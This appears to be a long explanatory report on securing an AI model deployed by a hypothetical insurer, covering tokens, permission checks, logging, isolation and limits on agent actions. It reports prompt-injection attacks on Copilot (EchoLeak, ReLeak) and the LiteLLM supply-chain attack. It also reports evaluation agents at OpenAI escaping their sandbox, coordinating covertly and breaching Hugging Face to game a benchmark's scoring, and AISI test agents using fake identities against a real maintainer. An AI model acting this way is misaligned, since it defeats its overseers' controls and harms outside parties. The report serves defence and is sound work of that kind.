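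A standard also protects only those who apply it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, more than 40 per cent of which offered tools without authentication. That may be acceptable for a server that reports the weather. But Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found flaws in every one, which is harder to excuse.

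In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing identity standards to identify AI agents, limit their access and log what they do. The paper proposes a demonstration project and sets no requirements, so the insurer can't yet cite a NIST standard for its assistant.

### When someone steals a token

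Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chatbot, which customers had connected to the Salesforce accounts that held their sales and customer data. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, the attackers copied data from those accounts between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and access keys. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. A filter on the chatbot's conversations would not have detected the theft, because the attackers accessed Salesforce directly with valid tokens.

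If a thief stole the insurer's shared credential and read ten records a second, copying all 400,000 would take about 11 hours. Replacing the credential every seven days, the minimum that Anthropic requires of its verified security customers, would usually come too late. A usage limit would help more. Because the assistant handles about 3,300 requests a day, the insurer could cap the credential at 5,000 records a day. Copying everything would then take 80 days.

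Delegated tokens reduce the loss further. If the login system issues one token per request, the average number valid at any moment is

$$N = \lambda T$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per minute and $T$ is the lifetime of a token in minutes. The insurer receives about 2.3 requests a minute. With a lifetime of five minutes, a thief who copied every token in the harness's memory would get about 12, each good for one customer's record and only until it expired. With a lifetime of eight hours, the thief would get about 1,100.

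These figures assume a single theft. An intruder who stays on the server can collect each new token as it arrives, up to 100,000 a month. An intruder who takes over the service that issues tokens can create one for any customer, so that service needs stronger protection than the assistant does.

The insurer can also bind each token to the program that received it. The harness holds a private key that never leaves its server, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. The harness signs every request with the private key, and the database checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who uses the token from another computer, as in the sixth of the insurer's ten failures, can't produce the signature, so the database refuses the request. OpenAI provides similar but cruder protection by requiring, by default, that requests for GPT-6 Cyber come from approved networks.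 Neither measure helps if the thief works from the insurer's own server. When Dantuluri and Sundi let their simulated attacker present the victim's identity along with the stolen token, the broker accepted the token, as they had expected.

Revoking a token should also cancel every narrower token derived from it. The database has to check for revocation, though, because if it checks only signatures and expiry times, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires. Short lifetimes limit that delay but don't suit long jobs. If the assistant monitors a claim for three weeks, it needs a way to get fresh tokens while the customer is logged out, and the credential for getting them may itself last three weeks. The insurer should keep that credential out of the harness, limit it to one claim and cancel it when the claim closes.

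## Controlling the data the system can reach and keep

A token that opens only record 20417 controls which record the assistant reads, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. The harness puts the record into the model's context (the text the model receives on each call), may write it to a log and may save part of it for later conversations, and each copy needs protection. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in four countries, says an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data, so a summary of a confidential medical report should generally be confidential too.

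| Stage | Control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Record each document's source and version; label its sensitivity | A genuine document can be wrong or out of date |
| Training | Leave customers' data out, or mask it | Anything the model has already learned |
| Retrieval | Check the asker's permissions | Permissions that are too wide; hidden instructions in permitted documents |
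| Context | Pass on only the fields the task needs | Misuse of those fields |
| Logs | Store document numbers in place of text; set a time limit | Personal details in the questions themselves |
| Memory | Give each note the permissions of its source | Notes with no recorded source |
| Deletion | Remove the original and everything made from it | Backups and exports |
| Outside services | Approve some, with contract terms; block others on work devices | Employees' own devices |

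### Collection and training

NSA recommends recording where data came from and protecting it with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, so changing one digit of the refund policy changes the code. A signature also shows who approved that version. Neither would catch the superseded policy that allowed 60 days, because that file is genuine and unaltered, so the insurer also has to record when each policy stops applying.

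Customers' letters are harder to protect once a model has been trained on them, because the model might repeat a passage to anyone and the insurer couldn't remove one letter from it by deleting a file. NSA suggests masking, which here means replacing real details with realistic invented ones. It also suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person but reduces accuracy somewhat.

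*Privacy Conductor* (2026) mentions another approach, which is to train a separate add-on to the model for each group of users with the same access. That might work for a claims department, but not for 400,000 customers who may each see only their own file. The insurer would do better to keep the letters in a database, which can block a request and delete a row.

### Masking comes after retrieval

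Suppose customer 20417 asks about storm damage, and the search returns a letter from her former husband because it describes the same storm. The letter includes his new address. A personal-data filter masks the address in the reply, but the letter stays in the context that the harness sends to the model on the next turn. The model could then put the address into an email or a tool call, which the reply filter doesn't check. The harness may also have logged the letter. Even the masked reply could reveal that he has moved, because no pattern in the filter matches that fact.

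aiuniti's *LLM Guardrails* puts the point briefly: "Catching the output does not undo the retrieval." The company sells monitoring of AI agents, but the order of events supports it. The insurer has to check permissions before the letter reaches the model.

Leaving that check to the model works badly. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Models refused 40 per cent of the unauthorised requests when they had no information about authorisation and 86 per cent when they had it, which still let through about one in seven. They completed only 61 to 63 per cent of the authorised requests in every condition. Some refusals cited only the sensitivity of the material ("this is HR data"), even though the user had permission.

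*Privacy Conductor* instead puts a gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate applies a policy that an accountable person wrote and that sets conditions on roles and relationships. It never reads the text of the request, so a customer can't influence its decision by writing "he said I could".

### Filtering before or after the search

The gate can remove forbidden documents before the search ranks them or afterwards. Consider a claims employee who may read 5 per cent of the insurer's letters. If the search fetches the 20 closest matches from the whole store and then discards those she may not read, she may be left with very few. Let $k$ be the number of letters fetched and $p$ the share she may read. If her permissions are unrelated to which letters match,

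$$\text{average number left} = kp, \qquad P(\text{none left}) \approx (1-p)^k$$

With $k = 20$ and $p = 0.05$, she gets one letter on average and none in 36 per cent of searches. The search would have to fetch 100 letters for her to get five on average. For a customer who may read only ten letters out of 4 million, it would have to fetch 2 million. Real questions often include names and policy numbers, which help the search find the right letters, so the loss would usually be smaller.

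Filtering first avoids this loss because the search considers only permitted letters. But the search index then needs permission data for every document, and some fast vector indexes become slower or less accurate when a filter excludes nearly everything. The insurer could also keep a separate store for each customer, which makes a mix-up between customers less likely, but documents that many people may read then need many copies or a shared store.

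Filtering by permission either before or after ranking can keep forbidden documents from the model, provided the filter finishes before the harness assembles the context. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested this on an assistant's saved memories. Search without permission checks put forbidden items into 82 per cent of 100,000 contexts. Two designs that checked permissions before ranking let none into 200,000 contexts, and filtering after ranking also let none through.

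Filtering first also found more of what the user was allowed to see than search without checks, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Recall among the top five results was 0.298 higher. Filtering first did no better than filtering afterwards, but the test was easy for the later filter, which fetched 20 items and never had to discard more than eight distractors. For the claims employee, the later filter would discard about 19 of the 20 items.

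It also matters whether the application or the database filters the data. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated 1,000 queries with the kinds of bug that programmers introduce when they write permission filters into an application, and two queries leaked data. None did when the database applied the rule to each row. If two in every 1,000 queries leaked, the insurer would have about 200 leaks a month, but this estimate is uncertain because it relies on only two cases and on the bugs the simulation assumed. A better reason to put the rule in the database is that it then applies even when a programmer forgets to write a filter.

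Learned filters are less dependable. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting document search, describes a confidentiality filter whose recall dropped to 74.35 per cent when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

Customer records need finer checks than letters because they are divided into fields. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates the question of whether the user may access this person's records from whether she may access this area of the business and this field. Software outside the model should make all three checks before the query runs. Suppose an employee asks for "Hale's claim". If the assistant asks her to choose among three people named Hale before the software has checked her permissions, she learns that all three are customers.

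The field check also supports minimisation, which means using no more data than the task requires. To investigate a double charge, the assistant needs the dates and amounts of the payments but not the customer's medical history, so the lookup shouldn't return that history.

### Permissions that are out of date or too wide

A search index often keeps its own copy of permissions because checking the main system every time would be slow. Suppose an employee moves from claims to marketing at 9 a.m. and the insurer removes her access at once, but the index copies permissions only at 2 a.m. For 17 hours, the assistant can still find claims letters for her. If she opened 30 an hour, she could read 240 in an eight-hour day. An agent working for her at ten records a second could read all 400,000 within the 17 hours.

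The possible damage from an old copy of a permission is the speed of access multiplied by how long the copy lasts. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a sales agent that performs 100 operations per time step. After the agent's permission was revoked, a copy that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, while a rule that required a new check after every 50 operations allowed 50. Counting operations suits fast agents because the limit doesn't depend on their speed, but it requires more frequent checks. The insurer could use this rule for records and accept an older copy of the permission for policy documents that anyone may read.

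Security rules can lag in the same way. Microsoft warns that changes to the data rules for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can take up to four hours to apply.

A current permission can still be wrong. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that many can see far more than anyone intended. The causes include sites shared with the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Finding a redundancy plan by hand might have taken an employee many hours, which protected the file, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired," as Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John.

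Companies seem aware of this risk. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software company CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The insurer should review who can open what before it connects a search tool, starting with anything open to all staff.

### EchoLeak

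Permission checks also can't stop an attack that uses only data the user may read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found such a flaw in Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. It has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes how it worked from the researchers' account:

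1. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained hidden instructions for Copilot.
2. Copilot read the email while working for the employee, who did not have to click anything.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and gathered sensitive data from internal files.
4. The attacker could obtain the data, and Copilot hid the source of the instructions from the employee.

The employee was allowed to read both the email and the files. The attack worked because Copilot put them in one context and treated a stranger's text as instructions. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could have leaked anything in that context, including the chat history and documents Copilot had fetched. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the broader point that checking a user's identity before retrieval doesn't protect against instructions planted in documents the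 user is allowed to read.

Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and finished fixing it on its own servers that month. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Aim Labs says the attack got past several existing guardrails. It offers its own guardrail as the remedy, although its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that a long-term fix would require redesigning agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

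On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* three more ways to steal data through Copilot with an email and no click from the user. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) says the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. The image route worked even though Microsoft had already blocked data theft through images after Rehberger's report.

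A firm can reduce the risk by keeping text from outsiders away from its private data. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting that stops Copilot from using external emails as source material. Microsoft leaves it off by default, so administrators have to turn it on.

### A confidentiality rule that missed two folders

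In early 2026, Copilot failed in a different way, without an attacker. Microsoft's customers can write data loss prevention rules, which stop software from using or sending specified information. One such rule bars Copilot from using the content of anything labelled "Confidential". Copilot may still list the item as a source, but it shouldn't summarise it.

For some weeks, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a report from one of the affected organisations, customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. In the advisory, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those folders, but didn't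 say whether the fault had always been there or arrived with an update.

*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* (ITPro) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the emails were the user's own. Microsoft also told the BBC, in a statement GMX carries too, that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" but that Copilot hadn't behaved as intended. Microsoft deployed a configuration update worldwide.

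The access controls worked, but the statement makes the policies sound more effective than they were. Copilot didn't apply the customers' rules to the two folders, even though the rules were still in place. That matters even when users see only their own emails, because someone could paste an unlabelled summary into a document that colleagues can open.

The control that failed was a fixed software rule, not a filter estimating whether an email looked confidential. Office365ITPros says testing Sent Items is easy, since confidential messages obviously end up there. After the fix arrived, it tested Copilot with an email labeled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot found the email but did not disclose its content. The insurer could place a similar message in every folder and ask Copilot about each one after every software update.

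Some gaps are by design. According to Microsoft, the label rule doesn't cover emails sent before 2025, calendar invitations or files stored outside two of its services. In Foundry, Microsoft enforces data security policies only on requests that carry a user's identity in its login system, though it logs other requests too. If the insurer's harness called a model there with one shared key, the insurer would have a record of a leak, but the policies wouldn't block it.

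### Logs, memory and deletion

A log can become a second, less protected copy of the data. If the insurer keeps full transcripts for a year, it will hold 1.2 million requests; with a 30-day limit, it will hold about 100,000. *AGL-1* (2026) lists the minimum that each retrieval record should contain: the query, who or what made it, the access decision, the reason for that decision, and the number and version of each source. Investigators can use these records to find out what the assistant read, so the log doesn't need a full copy of each letter. But the query may contain a customer's diagnosis, so the log still needs access limits and an expiry date.

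Saved memory needs permissions too. Suppose an employee handles the former husband's claim and the assistant saves a note of his new address. If all conversations share one memory, the assistant could retrieve the note when his former wife writes. The harness should save the source's permissions with the note and check them at each retrieval, as the designs in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* do.

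Deletion is difficult because one letter is stored as many objects. The search software splits it into passages and computes a vector for each, and the assistant may have saved notes about it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tags each vector with the document it came from, its source and version, and the batch in which it arrived. An operator can then withdraw one letter, or everything from a compromised sender, without rebuilding the store. An operator who misjudges how much to withdraw will leave related material in place or remove harmless documents.

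A vector hidden from search may stay in storage until the system purges it, and backups and exports can preserve it for longer. If the insurer restores last month's backup, a letter deleted since then comes back unless the insurer keeps a list of deletions and reapplies it. NSA advises organizations to erase a disk securely when they retire it, for example by destroying the key to encrypted data.

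### The attachment and the outside chatbot

Customers email their claims to the insurer, so it can't exclude external email to stop instructions hidden in attachments. Instead, it can have the assistant read each attachment in a separate session that has no access to customer records. That session returns only a policy number, a date and an amount, and ordinary software checks that each has the right form. Another session then opens the record without seeing the attachment, so a stranger's instructions and a customer's data never appear in the same context. Anything that doesn't fit those fields, such as a description of an accident, goes to an employee, which takes time. Software can also track where each piece of data came from and use that to decide which actions to allow.

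An employee who pastes a confidential claims file into an outside chatbot bypasses all of this. Permissions still help, since she can paste only files she can open. Software on her work computer could block the upload of a labelled file, but text she copies out of it may no longer carry the label. Rules on that computer also don't apply if she photographs the screen with her own phone. Microsoft's rules for Copilot can check text that an employee types into a prompt, but not the contents of a file uploaded with it.

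She may have used the chatbot because she wanted a summary of a 60-page file and the insurer offers no tool for that. If so, a ban may only lead her to do the same thing on her phone. Firms that postponed Copilot to protect their data may therefore have encouraged some employees to use services the firms control even less, though the CoreView survey doesn't establish this. The insurer should provide an approved service whose contract says how long the supplier keeps prompts, whether it may train on them and how the insurer can get them deleted. Staff also need a short rule that names the approved service and says which kinds of file they may put into it.

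To find out how common unapproved use is, the insurer can count connections from its network to known AI services and ask staff which tools they use and why. It should also ask about tools they have built. John cites Microsoft's figure that more than 80 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use active agents made with software that needs little or no programming, so a claims employee could have built one without involving the IT department.

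Once the file is in the outside chatbot, the insurer can't recall it. The employee can delete the conversation and ask the supplier to erase its copies, but the terms of her personal account apply, not a contract the insurer negotiated. She should tell the insurer the same day which file she pasted and where, and she is more likely to do so if she won't lose her job for admitting it.

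## Isolating the machines and software underneath

The insurer's filters, tokens and permission checks are all programs, and they give no protection if an attacker alters them or another program bypasses them. Two of the insurer's ten failures happen this way. In one, the altered software package reads the server's passwords and keys. In the other, the script bypasses the gateway to reach the internet.

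An input/output guardrail can't detect either failure because it examines only the text that the harness passes to it. The altered package could copy the key to the records database and send it to an outside address without calling the model, so there would be no prompt or reply for the filter to read. An open network route also produces no text for the filter, since it is only a firewall setting until some program uses it.

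### Controls on servers, networks and software

A **sandbox** is a closed environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine. One kind, a container, shares the core of the machine's operating system with other programs, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is harder to escape, but it needs more memory and starts more slowly.

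Separating networks limits which servers can connect to each other, so an intruder in the document search can't go straight to the payment system. **Egress control** restricts which outside addresses a system may connect to. The insurer's harness might need to reach only its model supplier, its email provider and its bank. If the firewall blocks every other address, stolen data can leave only through those three.

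Passwords and keys shouldn't sit in files or settings that every program on the server can read. A secrets manager stores them separately, gives each program only the ones it needs and logs each request. Short expiry times further limit the damage from a leaked key, as they do for agents' tokens.

A harness may depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers. Pinning fixes each package's exact version and hash, so the installer rejects any file that differs. Model files need the same check. Some older model formats can also run code when loaded, so the insurer should choose formats that hold only data. Pinning doesn't help if a package was already malicious when the insurer recorded its hash.

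Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its owner's filters. To protect the weights, the owner can encrypt them, keep few copies and cap outgoing traffic. With a cap of 100 megabits a second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours, which gives someone time to notice. The insurer rents its main model, so its supplier is responsible for protecting the weights.

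A spending cap limits the losses from looping agents and stolen keys. If the insurer normally pays its supplier $200 a day, a daily cap of $400 would stop a looping agent, or a thief using the insurer's key from another computer, before the bill reached thousands of dollars. Reaching the cap would also take the assistant offline for the rest of the day, which might be an attacker's only goal.

Backups let the insurer restore records that an agent or an intruder has deleted, provided the harness can't change the backups too. With one backup a night, the insurer could lose up to a day's work, or about 3,300 requests. Backups can't undo the theft of data, and restoring an old copy of a server may bring back the altered package.

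### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using 898 tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had left off the filters that protect its public products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. This left the infrastructure to contain the agents.

The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet, but they needed to install software. OpenAI gave them a package server inside its own network, which could fetch packages from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI identifies this server as the agents' main way out. When one agent tried to connect to the internet directly, network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited flaws in the package server, which had internet access.

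The agents also used the server to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate, partly because METR had to rely on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read much of the material.

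Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers, so that they could fool it.

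Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account of the attack. The company published it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. A malicious dataset caused a processing server to run the attacker's code. The agents then took credentials from the server and moved into several clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. OpenAI later found that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

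| What the companies assumed | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in sandboxes can't reach the internet | The package server passed on their requests | OpenAI removed the server from these sandboxes and is adding independent layers of network blocks |
| Agents can't contact each other | They left messages on the server they shared | OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to evaluations |
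| The agents' shared credential gives limited rights | A flaw let agents use it to become administrators | OpenAI stopped giving new workloads that credential |
| Agents can't get out of their containers | Two took control of the virtual machine around them | OpenAI now requires isolated virtual machines for risky code |
| A dataset sent to Hugging Face is only data | One ran code on a processing server | Hugging Face closed that route and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run |

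OpenAI's staff had seen warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After the package server failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had made themselves administrators. It blocked the flaw, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

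OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over. Under its new rules, staff must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Stolen keys also keep working after an intrusion ends, so cleaning up has to include replacing the keys as well as the machines. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They could use it to create valid administrator tokens, so they regained control without exploiting a new flaw.

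Controls on the model can make such incidents less likely, but they don't rule them out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that using ChatGPT's production harness and system instructions can make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tests. But if the same ratio had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it, and one agent's discovery was enough to open a route for others.

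OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This test favours the current monitors, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve their detection of this behaviour. METR didn't check either claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

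### Models that anyone can download

When Hugging Face began investigating, it sent records of the attack to models hosted by commercial providers. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company.

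Whoever runs a downloadable model decides which filters it has, which networks it can reach and what it logs. The provider's account bans, identity checks and hosted filters don't apply to that copy. Hugging Face used this freedom to defend itself, but an attacker would have it too. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models in the July break-in.

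Those models were closed, so keeping weights private didn't prevent the attack. It did let OpenAI shut the main model down afterwards, which a developer can't fully do once outsiders have copied the weights. By 23 July the company had reported stopping workloads on that family of models and locking down the weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies left in their original locations.

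A developer's best opportunity to reduce the risk is therefore before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves the model with less harmful knowledge to recover. It can also train the model to refuse, although a skilled user can weaken refusals with further training. The developer should therefore also test a copy deliberately retrained to comply, which is closer to what an attacker would run. If the results are bad, the developer can release a weaker model or offer the strong one only through its own servers. Publishing a guard model alongside the weights would help the insurer if it ran the model itself, but wouldn't restrain a fraudster who left the guard model out.

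### The compromise of LiteLLM

Attackers can also use the software around a model against its operator. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an application's requests to models from different suppliers. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes how the gateway can run filters before and after each call, and LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists Amazon's Bedrock filters as an option. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages.

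In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to a security scanner called Trivy. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated build system used it without pinning its version. The build system also stored LiteLLM's publishing credentials where the scanner could read them. The attackers took the credentials and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same origin and says the malware ran on installation.

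The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but didn't belong to the company. A firm could have switched on every filter in LiteLLM and still lost its keys, because the theft didn't involve a model. Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code wouldn't have revealed the malware either, because the attackers never changed that code.

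FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the attack to PyPI, which quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. A server that installed the newest version once a day, at a random time, would have had about a 3 per cent chance of getting a malicious one, compared with 67 per cent for a server that did so every hour.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack didn't affect customers who ran its official container, because the container pins its dependencies to fixed versions. Firms that had never chosen LiteLLM could still install it through another package that depended on it without pinning a version.

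LiteLLM has since separated the stages of its build system and begun signing its containers so users can check where the containers came from. It also planned to replace its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages.

In July, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI statement quoted on the software developer Willison's blog. The rule protects firms that have chosen an old version but haven't recorded its hash. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers published new versions.

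### The insurer's package and script

If the insurer pins every dependency and waits seven days before accepting a new version, an altered package is much less likely to reach its server. Somebody noticed the malicious LiteLLM versions within an hour, so a seven-day wait would have avoided them. A more patient attacker might hide malware for months, longer than the wait would cover.

If an altered package gets in anyway, it has the same access as the harness. The insurer should therefore keep the bank's key out of the harness and give it to a small, separate refund service. That service would accept only a payment number and an amount, and check both before paying. The package could still request refunds, but it couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

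Egress control would stop the package from sending the data it collects to an unfamiliar network address. The package could still email the data, because the harness has permission to send email. The insurer could prevent most of this by using a separate mail service that sends messages only to addresses already in the customer's record. If the insurer finds the package later, it should replace every key on that server and rebuild the server from a copy made before the package arrived.

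The insurer can block the script's connection more simply, by setting its firewall so that only the gateway may connect to the internet. The rule should sit on a separate network device, because a script with administrator rights could change a rule on its own server. If the device logs each blocked connection, the insurer would also learn that the script exists.

The gateway then becomes the obvious target, as the package server did at OpenAI. It should accept only a few fixed kinds of request, such as "send this email" or "look up this payment", and identify the program that makes each one. A gateway that fetches any address on request would relay the script's traffic.

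### What isolation costs

Each of these blocks also prevents something useful. If 2 per cent of the insurer's requests contain a link to a garage's repair estimate, there are about 2,000 links a month that the assistant can't open. Employees would spend 100 hours a month opening them, at three minutes each. The insurer could save most of that time by opening the links in a sandbox with no customer data and treating the returned text as untrusted.

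Waiting seven days to install updates also gives attackers time to study a supplier's fix for a serious flaw and learn how to exploit servers that don't have it yet. The insurer needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes, with a person checking that each one is genuine.

OpenAI faced the same trade-off before the break-in. It allowed the package server because some work required outside software. After the break-in, it paused some training to strengthen security, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

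The insurer needs less isolation because its assistant doesn't write software or install packages while it works. The insurer should start with the firewall rule, since that one change blocks the script and closes the altered package's easiest way out. A separate virtual machine for each customer's conversation would cost much more and can wait until the assistant has to open attachments or run code.

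## Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

Once the firewall forces the assistant's actions through a gateway, the gateway has to allow or block each one. Choosing correctly can be hard because a harmful action may look proper. When the assistant refunds the same payment several times, each call comes from the right program, carries a valid token, names a real payment and refunds no more than $200.

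### Removing or narrowing a tool

An assistant without a refund tool can't pay a wrong refund, whatever it reads. But employees would have to issue every refund, so removing a tool makes most sense when the assistant rarely needs it. The insurer's assistant, for example, has to answer customers but probably never has to write to someone who hasn't written to it.

If the assistant does need a tool, engineers can restrict its arguments, the details the model fills in. A refund tool that takes an account number and an amount lets the model choose both. If the tool takes only a payment number, the refund service can look up the amount itself and return the money to the account it came from. The model might still name the wrong payment, but it can't increase the amount or divert the money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes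 two research systems of this kind. Progent generates rules about tools and their arguments, and Conleash reuses a person's earlier approval only for calls within the same limits.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents given too broad a tool had acted against real targets during testing. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other nine runs were apparently all Mythos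 5, about a fifth of the 43 that used it.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

None of these agents broke out of its sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something nobody intended. He contrasts it with the containment failure at OpenAI, where agents defeated their controls. A list of permitted addresses might not have prevented AISI's worst case, because an agent may well need to download tools from GitHub. AISI would have had to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking agents from creating accounts or proposing code there.

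Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the actions were not independent. In some runs, a faulty task description led agents to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs without that fault. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

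The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. By October, AISI had tightened its internet controls, added real-time monitoring of tests, and resumed most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

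### Limiting amounts and rates

Suppose the bank is slow to confirm a $200 refund, and the assistant treats the delay as a failure and keeps retrying. Fifty calls, each valid on its own, would cost the insurer $10,000. If the refund service accepts only one refund per claim, the loss is at most $200, whatever the model outputs.

The refund service has to keep the count itself, because the model starts each new conversation with an empty context. If two calls for the same claim arrive at the same moment and the service checks both before paying either, it will find no earlier refund and pay twice. To prevent this, it should reserve the claim number in a database before it contacts the bank, and the database should reject a second reservation. If the bank doesn't respond, the service should check the status of the first payment instead of sending another.

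A customer could get around the rule by opening more claims, so the insurer also needs a limit per customer.

| Rules in force | Most that 50 calls for $200 can cost |
|---|---|
| $200 per refund | $10,000 |
| One refund per claim; all calls concern one claim | $200 |
| One refund per claim; one customer opens 50 claims | $10,000 |
| One refund per claim and two per customer each month; one customer opens 50 claims | $400 |

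A fraudster with 50 stolen accounts would still get $10,000. If the insurer pays about 3,000 refunds a month, or 100 a day, capping the whole assistant at 150 a day would limit losses to $30,000 a day. These limits will sometimes stop an honest customer, such as one whose bank paid three premiums twice, and she would have to wait for an employee.

### Asking a person first

The insurer could have an employee approve every refund. In OpenAI's agent kit, a call that needs approval pauses the run before the tool runs. The harness saves the run's state and resumes from there once someone has decided, even if that takes hours. For security work, OpenAI advises refusing the action if nobody answers in time.

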